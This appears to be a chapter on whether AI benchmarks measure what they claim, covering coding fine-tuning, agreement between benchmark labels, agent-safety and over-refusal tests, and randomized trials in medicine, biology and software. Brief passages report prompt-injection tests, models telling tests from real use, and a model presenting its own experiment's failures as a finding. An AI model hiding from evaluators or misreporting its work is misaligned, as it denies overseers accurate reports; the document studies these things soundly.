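*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven public models, which other teams had fine-tuned on records of agents fixing software problems, with the models they were built on. Three of the paper's four other tests use code from Django, the project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, so improvement should have carried over easily. The fourth, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained programming problems. The counts and medians here come from the published scores, and changes are in percentage points.

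| Test | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 0 | +27.4 |
| Writing a function from its description | 6 | 1 | +2.5 |
| Completing a half-written function | 1 | 6 | −5.0 |
| Repairing a broken function | 1 | 6 | −6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 | −0.9 |

Apart from SWE-bench, 18 of the 28 results were worse and 10 were better. But results for writing functions improved modestly and fairly consistently, which is a little more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that gains do not transfer.

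Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on each of the three Django tasks. Each of the six resulting models improved on the task it was trained on. On the other tests, 13 of 18 results were worse and 5 were better.

Some of the losses have little to do with programming skill. Across the three Django tests, 47.2% of the answers that went from right to wrong failed on formatting or indentation, often because the model wrote as if it were still operating an agent's tools. The other 52.8% contained real programming errors.

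The fine-tuning did teach the models to work as agents. A 32-billion-parameter model running in agent software with a limit of ten steps wrote 8.6% of the functions correctly before fine-tuning and 39.6% after. Without that software, the figures were 64.1% and 66.6%. A team planning to use the same software has good reason to want the fine-tuned model, but the model's SWE-bench score would be a poor reason to choose it for code completion.

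These were fairly small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, and each got one attempt per problem. The results show what narrow fine-tuning can do to such models, but they aren't evidence that the much broader training of leading models fails to generalize.

### When preparing for the test is worthwhile

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue for giving every language model the same preparation before a test, because nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task, and developers usually adapt base models before use anyway. They compare this to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Such training gave runners an advantage, but the organizers did not ban it, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare. Before equal preparation, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models,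 and Pythia did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families improved with computation in much the same way.

Preparing for a benchmark can also build the ability it is meant to measure, especially when its tasks cover most of that ability. Breadth can also make it harder to raise the score by training on only a few tasks, though Gordienko and colleagues found that the number of tasks a developer would have to train on depends on how the benchmark combines task scores. Leading models seem to have improved broadly at coding. On the Django tests, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 8 points at writing functions, 13 at completing them and 18 at repairing them. Shibaev and colleagues created these tests, so OpenAI could hardly have tuned its models to them, although Django's code has been public for years and both models may have seen it.

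Equal preparation suits a buyer such as the hospital laboratory, which would train any model on its own slides before using it. Scores without the extra training are more useful to someone who will use a model as released. The method also requires suitable training data and permission to fine-tune every model in the comparison. It does not remove answers that a model has already memorized, so a contaminated test still needs new questions.

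## Whether benchmarks named for the same ability agree

A buyer who reads that one model leads on "reasoning" and another on "safety" is relying on benchmark labels. A test can measure something other than its label suggests, even if no developer has trained a model for it. One way to check is to see whether tests with the same label rank models similarly.

### Can a finite test stand for a general ability?

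Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can measure a general ability such as visual or language understanding, because any dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context. Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, the forerunner of the language suite SuperGLUE. They compare such benchmarks to the museum in the Sesame Street book that inspired their title, which claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

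A benchmark suite could represent a huge range of tasks, even though it is finite, if its makers could list the tasks, weight them and draw from the list at random. Pollsters can estimate the opinions of millions from a sample of 1,000 voters because they know who the voters are and can draw names at random.

The argument is stronger on how benchmark makers choose tasks. Raji and colleagues would expect the makers of a real test of general ability to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability, but they mostly find collections of whatever was easy to get. They cite the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that machine learning researchers' long pursuit of better iris and mushroom classifiers seems to have had no effect on botany or mycology.

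The argument therefore refutes only broad claims that have no defined target. ImageNet accuracy predicted results on other web datasets well enough to support a fairly broad claim about sorting web photographs, even though nobody drew ImageNet's categories at random. That claim was specific enough for Fang and colleagues to show that it did not extend to practical datasets. It would have been hard to say whether their result counted against a claim about "visual understanding".

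Raji and colleagues accept much of this. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, and they approve of narrow ones, such as those for speech recognition, whose makers can compare the test with the job. They also concede that GLUE could in principle test one specific kind of generality, namely whether knowledge of a language learned on one task carries over to others. But no list of tasks can cover some targets. For example, nobody can sample the requests that people will make of a chatbot in two years, so a claim about them needs more support than a well-designed test.

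### How tests can check one another

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed comparing a test with other tests for evidence of its construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability it is named for. Researchers check whether tests of the same ability agree with each other (the convergent check) and whether they agree with each other more than with tests of different abilities (the discriminant check).

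Campbell and Fiske also wanted to separate the ability from the method of testing it. Suppose researchers test both reasoning and knowledge in two formats, multiple choice and written answers. If the two reasoning tests correlate at 0.8 and the two multiple-choice tests at 0.4, the scores depend more on the ability than on the format. If the figures are reversed, the scores mostly reflect how well models handle each format.

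Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. Researchers usually compare a new test with one they already trust, but few AI benchmarks have earned that trust, so the team compared groups of benchmarks. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, such as "knowledge", "refusal" or "bias", and computed the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks. They kept 48 benchmarks, dropping four because the best models scored hardly better than the median model and another four because the scores depended on answer formatting.

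The table shows the main differences between average correlations. It also shows a single correlation, between refusal and over-refusal. Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests, and a higher score means fewer such refusals.

| Comparison | All 53 models | Released before October 2024 | Released later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a label: capability minus safety | +0.29 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
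| Capability benchmarks: same label minus different label | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Refusal against over-refusal (correlation) | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Bias scores: same benchmark minus same group of people | +0.72 | +0.66 | +0.78 |
| BBQ accuracy: agreement with reasoning minus agreement with bias | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.18 |

Capability benchmarks agree with each other fairly well, so they pass the convergent check. They fail the discriminant check because, except in summarization, benchmarks with the same label agree no more closely than benchmarks with different labels. Safety benchmarks often fail the convergent check, as many correlations within the labels "refusal", "safety detection" and "bias" were close to zero or negative.

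The method works for refusal and over-refusal. Researchers created over-refusal tests to catch models that refuse too much, and models that refuse more harmful requests do tend to refuse more harmless ones.

### Reasoning and knowledge

Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks question by question. They used a standard formula from testing theory, in which a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

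1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single θ for each model and once with a separate θ for each model on each benchmark. If the two benchmarks measure different abilities, the separate values should predict held-out answers better than the shared one. They scored the predictions by AUC, which here measures how well the formula distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

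Modeling separate abilities instead of a single one raised AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks (95% interval 0.015 to 0.018), by 0.011 for pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark (0.010 to 0.011), and by 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks. A single ability therefore described a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark slightly better than it described two reasoning benchmarks. The intervals are narrow because they account only for the choice of questions. Using a different set of models could change the figures by more.

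The test conditions may have made the two kinds of benchmark more alike. Answers to multiple-choice questions could be at most five tokens (short pieces of text) long, so models could not write out their working. Their scores on law-school logic puzzles may therefore have depended less on reasoning than if they could.

### Shared formats

The bias benchmarks give the clearest evidence that format matters. Several of them score gender and race separately, and the gender and race scores from one benchmark correlated more strongly than two benchmarks' scores for the same kind of bias. The average difference was 0.72. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average correlation between different benchmarks' scores for the same kind of bias was at most 0.28. If the scores measured gender bias and racial bias, it should have been the higher of the two.

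In a second analysis, of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared label and a shared format each add to the agreement between two benchmarks. With three formats (multiple choice, exact written answers and written answers scored by a language model), the coefficients were 0.28 for format and 0.14 for label. When they used only two formats, scored by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and the one for label fell to −0.06.

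The second pair of figures doesn't establish that format drives agreement. A language model graded the answers on all but one of the refusal benchmarks and on none of the reasoning or comprehension ones. Two benchmarks with the same format were therefore almost always both refusal tests or both capability tests, and the team had already found that capability benchmarks agree whatever their labels. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, is more informative because its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests.

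### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or a reading error.

BBQ accuracy agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), partly because bias benchmarks hardly agree with each other in general. The result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends heavily on reasoning, but it does not rule out an effect of bias. BBQ also has a separate bias score, which developers report less often than accuracy.

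According to Desai and colleagues, developers reported only one bias benchmark, BBQ accuracy, for GPT-5 in 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026. Someone comparing such reports over time could mistake better reading comprehension for less bias.

Scores on another test, DecodingTrust-Fair, followed knowledge more than bias, by 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24), but in the opposite direction. In this test, models predict whether a person earns over $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and they lose points if their answers differ between groups. A model that knows more about real income gaps may therefore look less fair.

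Desai and colleagues also conclude that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour follow capability more closely than they follow other kinds of safety. The average difference is only 0.04, so this is much weaker evidence than the BBQ result. Some disagreement between benchmarks with the same label was also inevitable, because the groups are broad. "Unsafe behaviour", for example, covers a quiz on hazardous scientific knowledge, a test of flattery and a set of questions on risks from advanced AI.

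### Four meanings of "safe"

The word "safety" is just as ambiguous for AI agents. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks, three of which had results for the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The table shows scores for four of the models on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The R-Judge column gives the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless.

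| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B came first of the 18 on AgentHarm and last on this R-Judge measure. This may be partly because AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing a harmful task from failing at it, so a weak model can look safe. The median correlation across the benchmarks was 0.22. Wang and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate any of the tests, because they target different behaviours, but it means one score can't replace another.

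Tests that shared a narrower target agreed much more closely. AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models comply with forbidden requests, after adjustment for scores on two knowledge tests. The interval around this estimate was wide (0.17 to 0.97) because the comparison included only 19 models.

The results of a single test can also depend on the metric. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge, the average of accuracy on safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU scores, while accuracy on safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. The official metric is F1. A model that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision equals π, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2π / (1 + π), or 0.69 when π is 0.527. That would beat five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records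 to some extent.

When few models are tested, two benchmarks can appear to be related by chance. Across seven models, safer behaviour on AgentHarm seemed to go with worse results on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about the share expected from unrelated rankings.

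### One topic, two rankings

In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that takes a plain description of a use and finds relevant items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. They compared rankings of eight small models on an existing benchmark with their rankings on the items the tool found for the same subject.

The most striking example is knowledge of the Hindu religion. Models that ranked at the top on a multiple-choice benchmark for this subject could fall almost to the bottom on HellaSwag items on the same subject. One question in the multiple-choice benchmark is which gods are associated with a flying elephant. One HellaSwag item begins with advice on how to learn about ancient Hinduism, and the model has to choose a sensible continuation, which may take only common sense and a feel for how such articles read.

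HellaSwag's makers never offered it as a test of religious knowledge, so the example shows what can happen when a searcher groups items by topic, not that two rival benchmarks contradict each other. The comparison also covers only eight models. Kendall's tau between two unrelated rankings of eight models has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a moderate difference between rankings could easily be due to chance. Diddee and colleagues checked whether the small number of items explained the disagreements. For most subjects, small random samples of the original benchmark ranked the models fairly consistently, so the number of items can't be the whole explanation.

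They trace such reversals to changes in the scoring rule, in the skill that a label refers to, and in whether a model has to recall a fact or apply it. A search for "solving puzzles" returned a request for help with a crossword, whereas the matching benchmark asks how many objects in a row are not gold. Coverage within a label can also be uneven. When the tool searched for items on writing functions, 87% of the results were relevant for Python and 10% for the programming language Go. A company that writes software in Go would learn little from a "programming" score based on such items.

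### One general ability or common causes?

High agreement between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks has at least two possible explanations. Models may have a single general ability that both kinds of test draw on. Or the abilities may be separate but improve together, because developers who build larger models also tend to train them on more and better data. Similarly, pupils with more years of schooling are usually better at both French and chemistry, even though these are separate skills.

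Suppose that model size has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two tests, A and B, and that the tests have nothing else in common. They will still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. If two tests of one ability have a correlation of 0.90, the discriminant check finds a gap of only 0.09. To hold size constant, one can use the partial correlation

(r_AB − r_A r_B) / √((1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²))

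where r_AB is the correlation between the tests, and r_A and r_B are their correlations with size. This gives 0 for the unrelated pair and 0.47 for the related one. Desai and colleagues did not remove a general factor in this way, so their comparison may understate the differences between labels. But in this example the common cause only shrinks the gap, whereas they found none at all between capability labels.

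Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, provides some evidence on model size. The paper summarizes how much the benchmarks in a suite overlap with a number called the effective dimension. For k benchmarks, it equals

k / (1 + (k − 1)q)

where q is the average squared correlation between two different benchmarks. It is k if the benchmarks are unrelated and 1 if they all rank models identically. For 295 models on 12 language benchmarks, it was 2.11, which corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.65. Among the better half of the models, it rose to 4.80, or a typical correlation of 0.37. Adjusting for the number of parameters in each model raised it only to 5.11, or 0.35.

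Size therefore explains little of the agreement that remains among the better models. This does not establish a general ability, because parameter counts leave out the amount and quality of training data. The fall in correlation from 0.65 to 0.37 also does not prove that strong models have more distinct abilities, because selecting models by their average score itself lowers the correlations. A model that is weak on one test has to be strong on another to be selected.

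Experiments that train a model for one test provide a more direct check. Shibaev and colleagues' seven coding models all improved on SWE-bench Verified, but most of their other coding results got worse. That is hard to explain if one ability determines all the scores. A buyer comparing ordinary models may make the same choice under either explanation. The difference matters more when a developer has trained a model in an unusual way, because its high score on one test may then be a poor guide to its scores on others.

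### Abilities outside the suite

Wang mainly argues that a suite of benchmarks can miss important abilities no matter how many items each benchmark has. Wang treats a model's abilities as a shape in a many-dimensional space, and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. Two shapes can have the same width in every measured direction and still differ in other directions. Wang concludes that on three leaderboards this blind spot is 26 to 385 times as large as the gap between the top two models.

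Those multiples are not informative. The theory places every shape inside a ball of radius R, so two shapes can differ by at most 2R. On the three leaderboards, 2R is 10.1, 14.6 and 8.6, but the calculated blind spots are 21.2, 27.6 and 16.1, so they don't rule out any possible difference. The calculation also uses angles of 1.88 to 2.10 radians, although the paper's formula can't give more than a right angle, or 1.57. The theory further assumes that benchmark scores change almost in a straight line with ability and that the shapes are convex, meaning they have no dents.

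The paper also estimates a 38% to 49% chance that the top two models would swap places if the test covered every ability. Its basic formula assumes that the hidden abilities are independent of the measured ones. The table shows how much this assumption matters in a simple case with one measured and one hidden ability, each with a standard deviation of 1, where models are ranked by the sum of the two. Each entry is the chance that the model leading on the measured ability is worse overall.

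| Lead on the measured ability | Abilities independent | Correlation of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 48% | 46% |
| 1.00 | 24% | 6% |

The assumption of independence matters a great deal when a model has a clear lead, but hardly at all for near-ties, because a tiny lead is almost no evidence of overall quality whether or not the assumption holds. Wang's data also count against independence. Rankings from accuracy tests, human votes and scoring by language models have an average correlation of 0.75, so a model that does well by one method usually does well by the others.

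The most useful evidence doesn't depend on the theory. Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks into two sets of six, 500 times, and ranked the better 148 models on each set. Different models came first on the two sets in 92% of the splits, and on average 2.83 of the top five models differed between the sets. This is unsurprising with so many similar models, but it is a good reason to treat the leaders as a group.

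### Why agreement isn't enough

Tests can also agree because they share an error, so a convergent check can favour tests that measure the target less well. Suppose that two tests each measure the target plus an error of their own, and that the target and each error have a variance of 1. The tests have a correlation of 0.50 with each other and 0.71 with the target. If both tests also share an error with a variance of 2, such as a reward for long answers, their correlation with each other rises to 0.75, but their correlation with the target falls to 0.50.

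Low agreement is more informative, provided that both tests are supposed to measure the same target. If two tests have a correlation of r with each other, they can't both have a correlation with the target above

√((1 + r) / 2)

Two bias tests that correlate with each other at 0.28 cannot both correlate with the target above 0.80. But two tests can correlate almost perfectly with each other and both be unrelated to the target.

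The limit doesn't apply if the label covers several separate things. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which combines five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. A baby can score well on one sign and poorly on another, and a doctor would not discard a sign for that reason. If agent safety is like this, a company needs to measure resistance to hidden instructions separately from refusal of harmful tasks, and a low correlation between them is a reason to run both tests.

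## Whether scores predict results in real use

A more direct way to check a benchmark is to compare its scores with outcomes in real use. A buyer usually wants to know how much better people do a job with a model than without it, but most benchmarks measure how well the model does alone. A clinic could buy a model that passes every medical exam and gain nothing from it if patients leave out important symptoms, ignore the model's answers or would have known what to do anyway.

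In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) define a system's utility as the change in what a person can do because of using it. This change can be measured against how well the person would do now without help, or how well they did before ever using the system. An AI tutor that raises today's homework marks might show a gain on the first comparison but none on the second, because pupils do no better in next month's exam. Randomized trials in medicine, biology and software have made the first comparison by randomly assigning who works with AI, or which tasks they use it for, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance.

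### Medical advice from chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, run between August and October 2024, in which 1,298 adults in the UK read about a health problem and imagined having it. Participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

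Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
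| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with models, but its odds of naming conditions successfully were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with models succeeded at naming conditions, about 47% of the control group would have.

The 60-point gap in the first column probably exaggerates how much worse people did than a model answering alone. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists were more likely to be marked correct. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model alone may well have listed more. Level of care is a fairer comparison because each answer was a single choice. The gap there was about 12 points, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

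Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases when talking with people, compared with 91% to 99% when given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's opening message left out details the model needed. In seven of those, the person added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

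More was lost after the model made its suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, and 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers were relevant. People were therefore hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Even if every correct answer came from the model, people kept a correct suggestion only about half of the time (34.5% divided by an average of 69%). At that rate, even if a model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, only about half of its users would name one. A model that explained its suggestions better might help people more than one with a higher exam score.

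Bean and colleagues tested whether exam questions could have predicted the results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with their users' scores on the matching scenarios. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%, but in several cases a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

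The exam scores were clearly a poor guide to how often people would succeed. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence, because some scenarios had few matching questions. One had only six, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 16 points, enough to hide a modest relationship. Three models are also too few to tell whether models with higher exam scores work better for the public.

Simulated users did not behave like real people either. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than people did. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing care in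 one scenario than in another, people using GPT-4o scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores were unrelated to people's scores.

The participants were not ill or frightened, and they had a written description of their symptoms to copy from, so real patients might do better or worse. All three models are more than two years old, and the trial doesn't measure how well people do with current ones.

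### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading language models had been outscoring experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. From June to August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

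The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table compares the result with the success rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial and with the average forecast of subject experts and experienced forecasters.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
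| Observed | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Under both sets of expectations, the models would more than double the success rate. The trial found no significant difference, but this doesn't show that the models had no effect. The observed success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

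The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% of people to about 12%, a trial like theirs would detect that improvement only 36% of the time. To rule out a worrying effect, they would have needed an interval that excluded every effect large enough to matter.

Other measures suggest the models helped a little. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, although it was one of several comparisons. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but these results are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step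 has also passed the earlier ones.

A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. A modest benefit is most likely, but no benefit is still possible.

How much the models helped seems to have depended on the task. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA, the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Benchmark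 questions are usually written by experts in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong.

The researchers supplied the laboratory and its materials and simplified some tasks, so success would not have shown that a novice could do such a project alone. The results also don't set a limit on what novices could do with the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them as a worst-case estimate.

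### Experienced programmers

METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models of the time. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

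A careful reading of a coding benchmark would have given some warning of this result, although a high pass rate alone would have suggested the opposite. By METR's later estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed tasks that take a person much more than half an hour, even when it only had to pass the tests. These jobs were much longer, and the projects had high standards.

The trial was small, and the developers in it had less to gain from the tools than most, since they already knew their code. A newcomer to a project might have saved a lot of time with them.

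METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

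Suppose a developer's jobs are all equally long, and AI saves 40% of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps half of the jobs on which AI helps out of the trial, the remaining ones make up only a third of it, and the measured saving falls to 13%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen the jobs. The same task selection bias can distort a benchmark suite. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record how long each job took.

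METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it could not say by how much. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to buy coding tools now.

### Research work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six newer models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt per task, with its own workspace and roughly the information a new employee would get.

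Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place. They scored 166 and 169 respectively on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In this round, the index would have been a fair guide to how well the two models did overall. Open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

It would have been a worse guide to how much of the work they could take over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models met 65% of the requirements on which Epoch would judge an employee. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every task, so the figure doesn't show that the models could do 65% of the job. The requirements they missed were often the harder ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key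 finding about the models it was testing.

Kelly Hong repeated the comparison in November with newer models, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in a later *Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. When Hong graded their work by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

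A 17-point gap between two models is large, but with only 11 tasks it could still be luck, depending on how much the gap varies from task to task. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the average gap has a standard error of 6 points, and a 17-point lead is very unlikely to be luck. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 9, and the lead is not statistically significant. Even with a standard deviation of 20 points, it would take about 64 tasks to establish a 5-point lead.

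Models that tie on a broad index can also have different strengths. Of the earlier pair, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. An organization that mostly writes software would have had reason to prefer Fable despite its slightly lower total.

Epoch's result also doesn't show which of the two newer models is better at work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, despite finding it weak at software engineering. Epoch's tasks are strong evidence about work at Epoch, but a law firm might reasonably give more weight to the legal tasks in GDPx.

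Epoch's choice of tasks also made it more likely that Fable 5.1 would do none of them well enough. Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch had kept the task, the October result might have been one task in 12 done well enough instead of none in 11. The average score would have risen only from 65% to 68%, even if Fable had scored 100% on the chart.

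### Decisions that scores informed well and badly

Scores have been most useful for shortlisting models. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, the best agent at first completed 2.5% of projects to a standard that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise may come from better agent software. Still, the models that developers presented as more capable did complete more paid work, so choosing the newest would have served a buyer well. But the buyer would have been badly wrong to infer from high scores on other benchmarks that the model could finish most projects unaided.

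A score can support handing over a job, as it did with the removed charting task. Epoch now partly automates its basic charts. The test was the job itself, done to the standard Epoch applies to its staff, so relying on the score required almost no assumption that skill at one kind of task carries over to another.

Test results can also justify a precaution. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). When serious harm is possible, a company can reasonably add safeguards without proof that novices do better on average with the model. The laboratory trial doesn't show that the companies were wrong, since its results are compatible with a doubling of novices' success. A reassuring test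 result would be harder to rely on, because the same report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

Models' scores when working alone poorly predicted how much they would help people. The medical trial shows this most clearly, because the same models and scenarios produced very different results once members of the public were involved. Medical training does not necessarily solve this problem. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which AI did better alone than doctors did with its help. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one.

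A system can also do well in its developer's own tests and then perform poorly in a hospital. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe a widely used system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that caught 33% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of cases, so the system did better than chance, but it missed far too many cases for a hospital to rely on it.

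That system is one of 28 cases they collected from education, medicine, law and software. They chose cases in which benchmark scores didn't reflect usefulness, so the collection can't show how often this happens. Estimating that would require a sample of AI projects chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, along with the benchmark scores buyers saw at the time.

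## Drawing test tasks from a defined target

To build a representative suite, its makers must also define the target and decide how much each part of it matters before they look for tasks or see any results. VTAB's makers wrote down a target but had no list of tasks to draw from.

### From a list of work to a score

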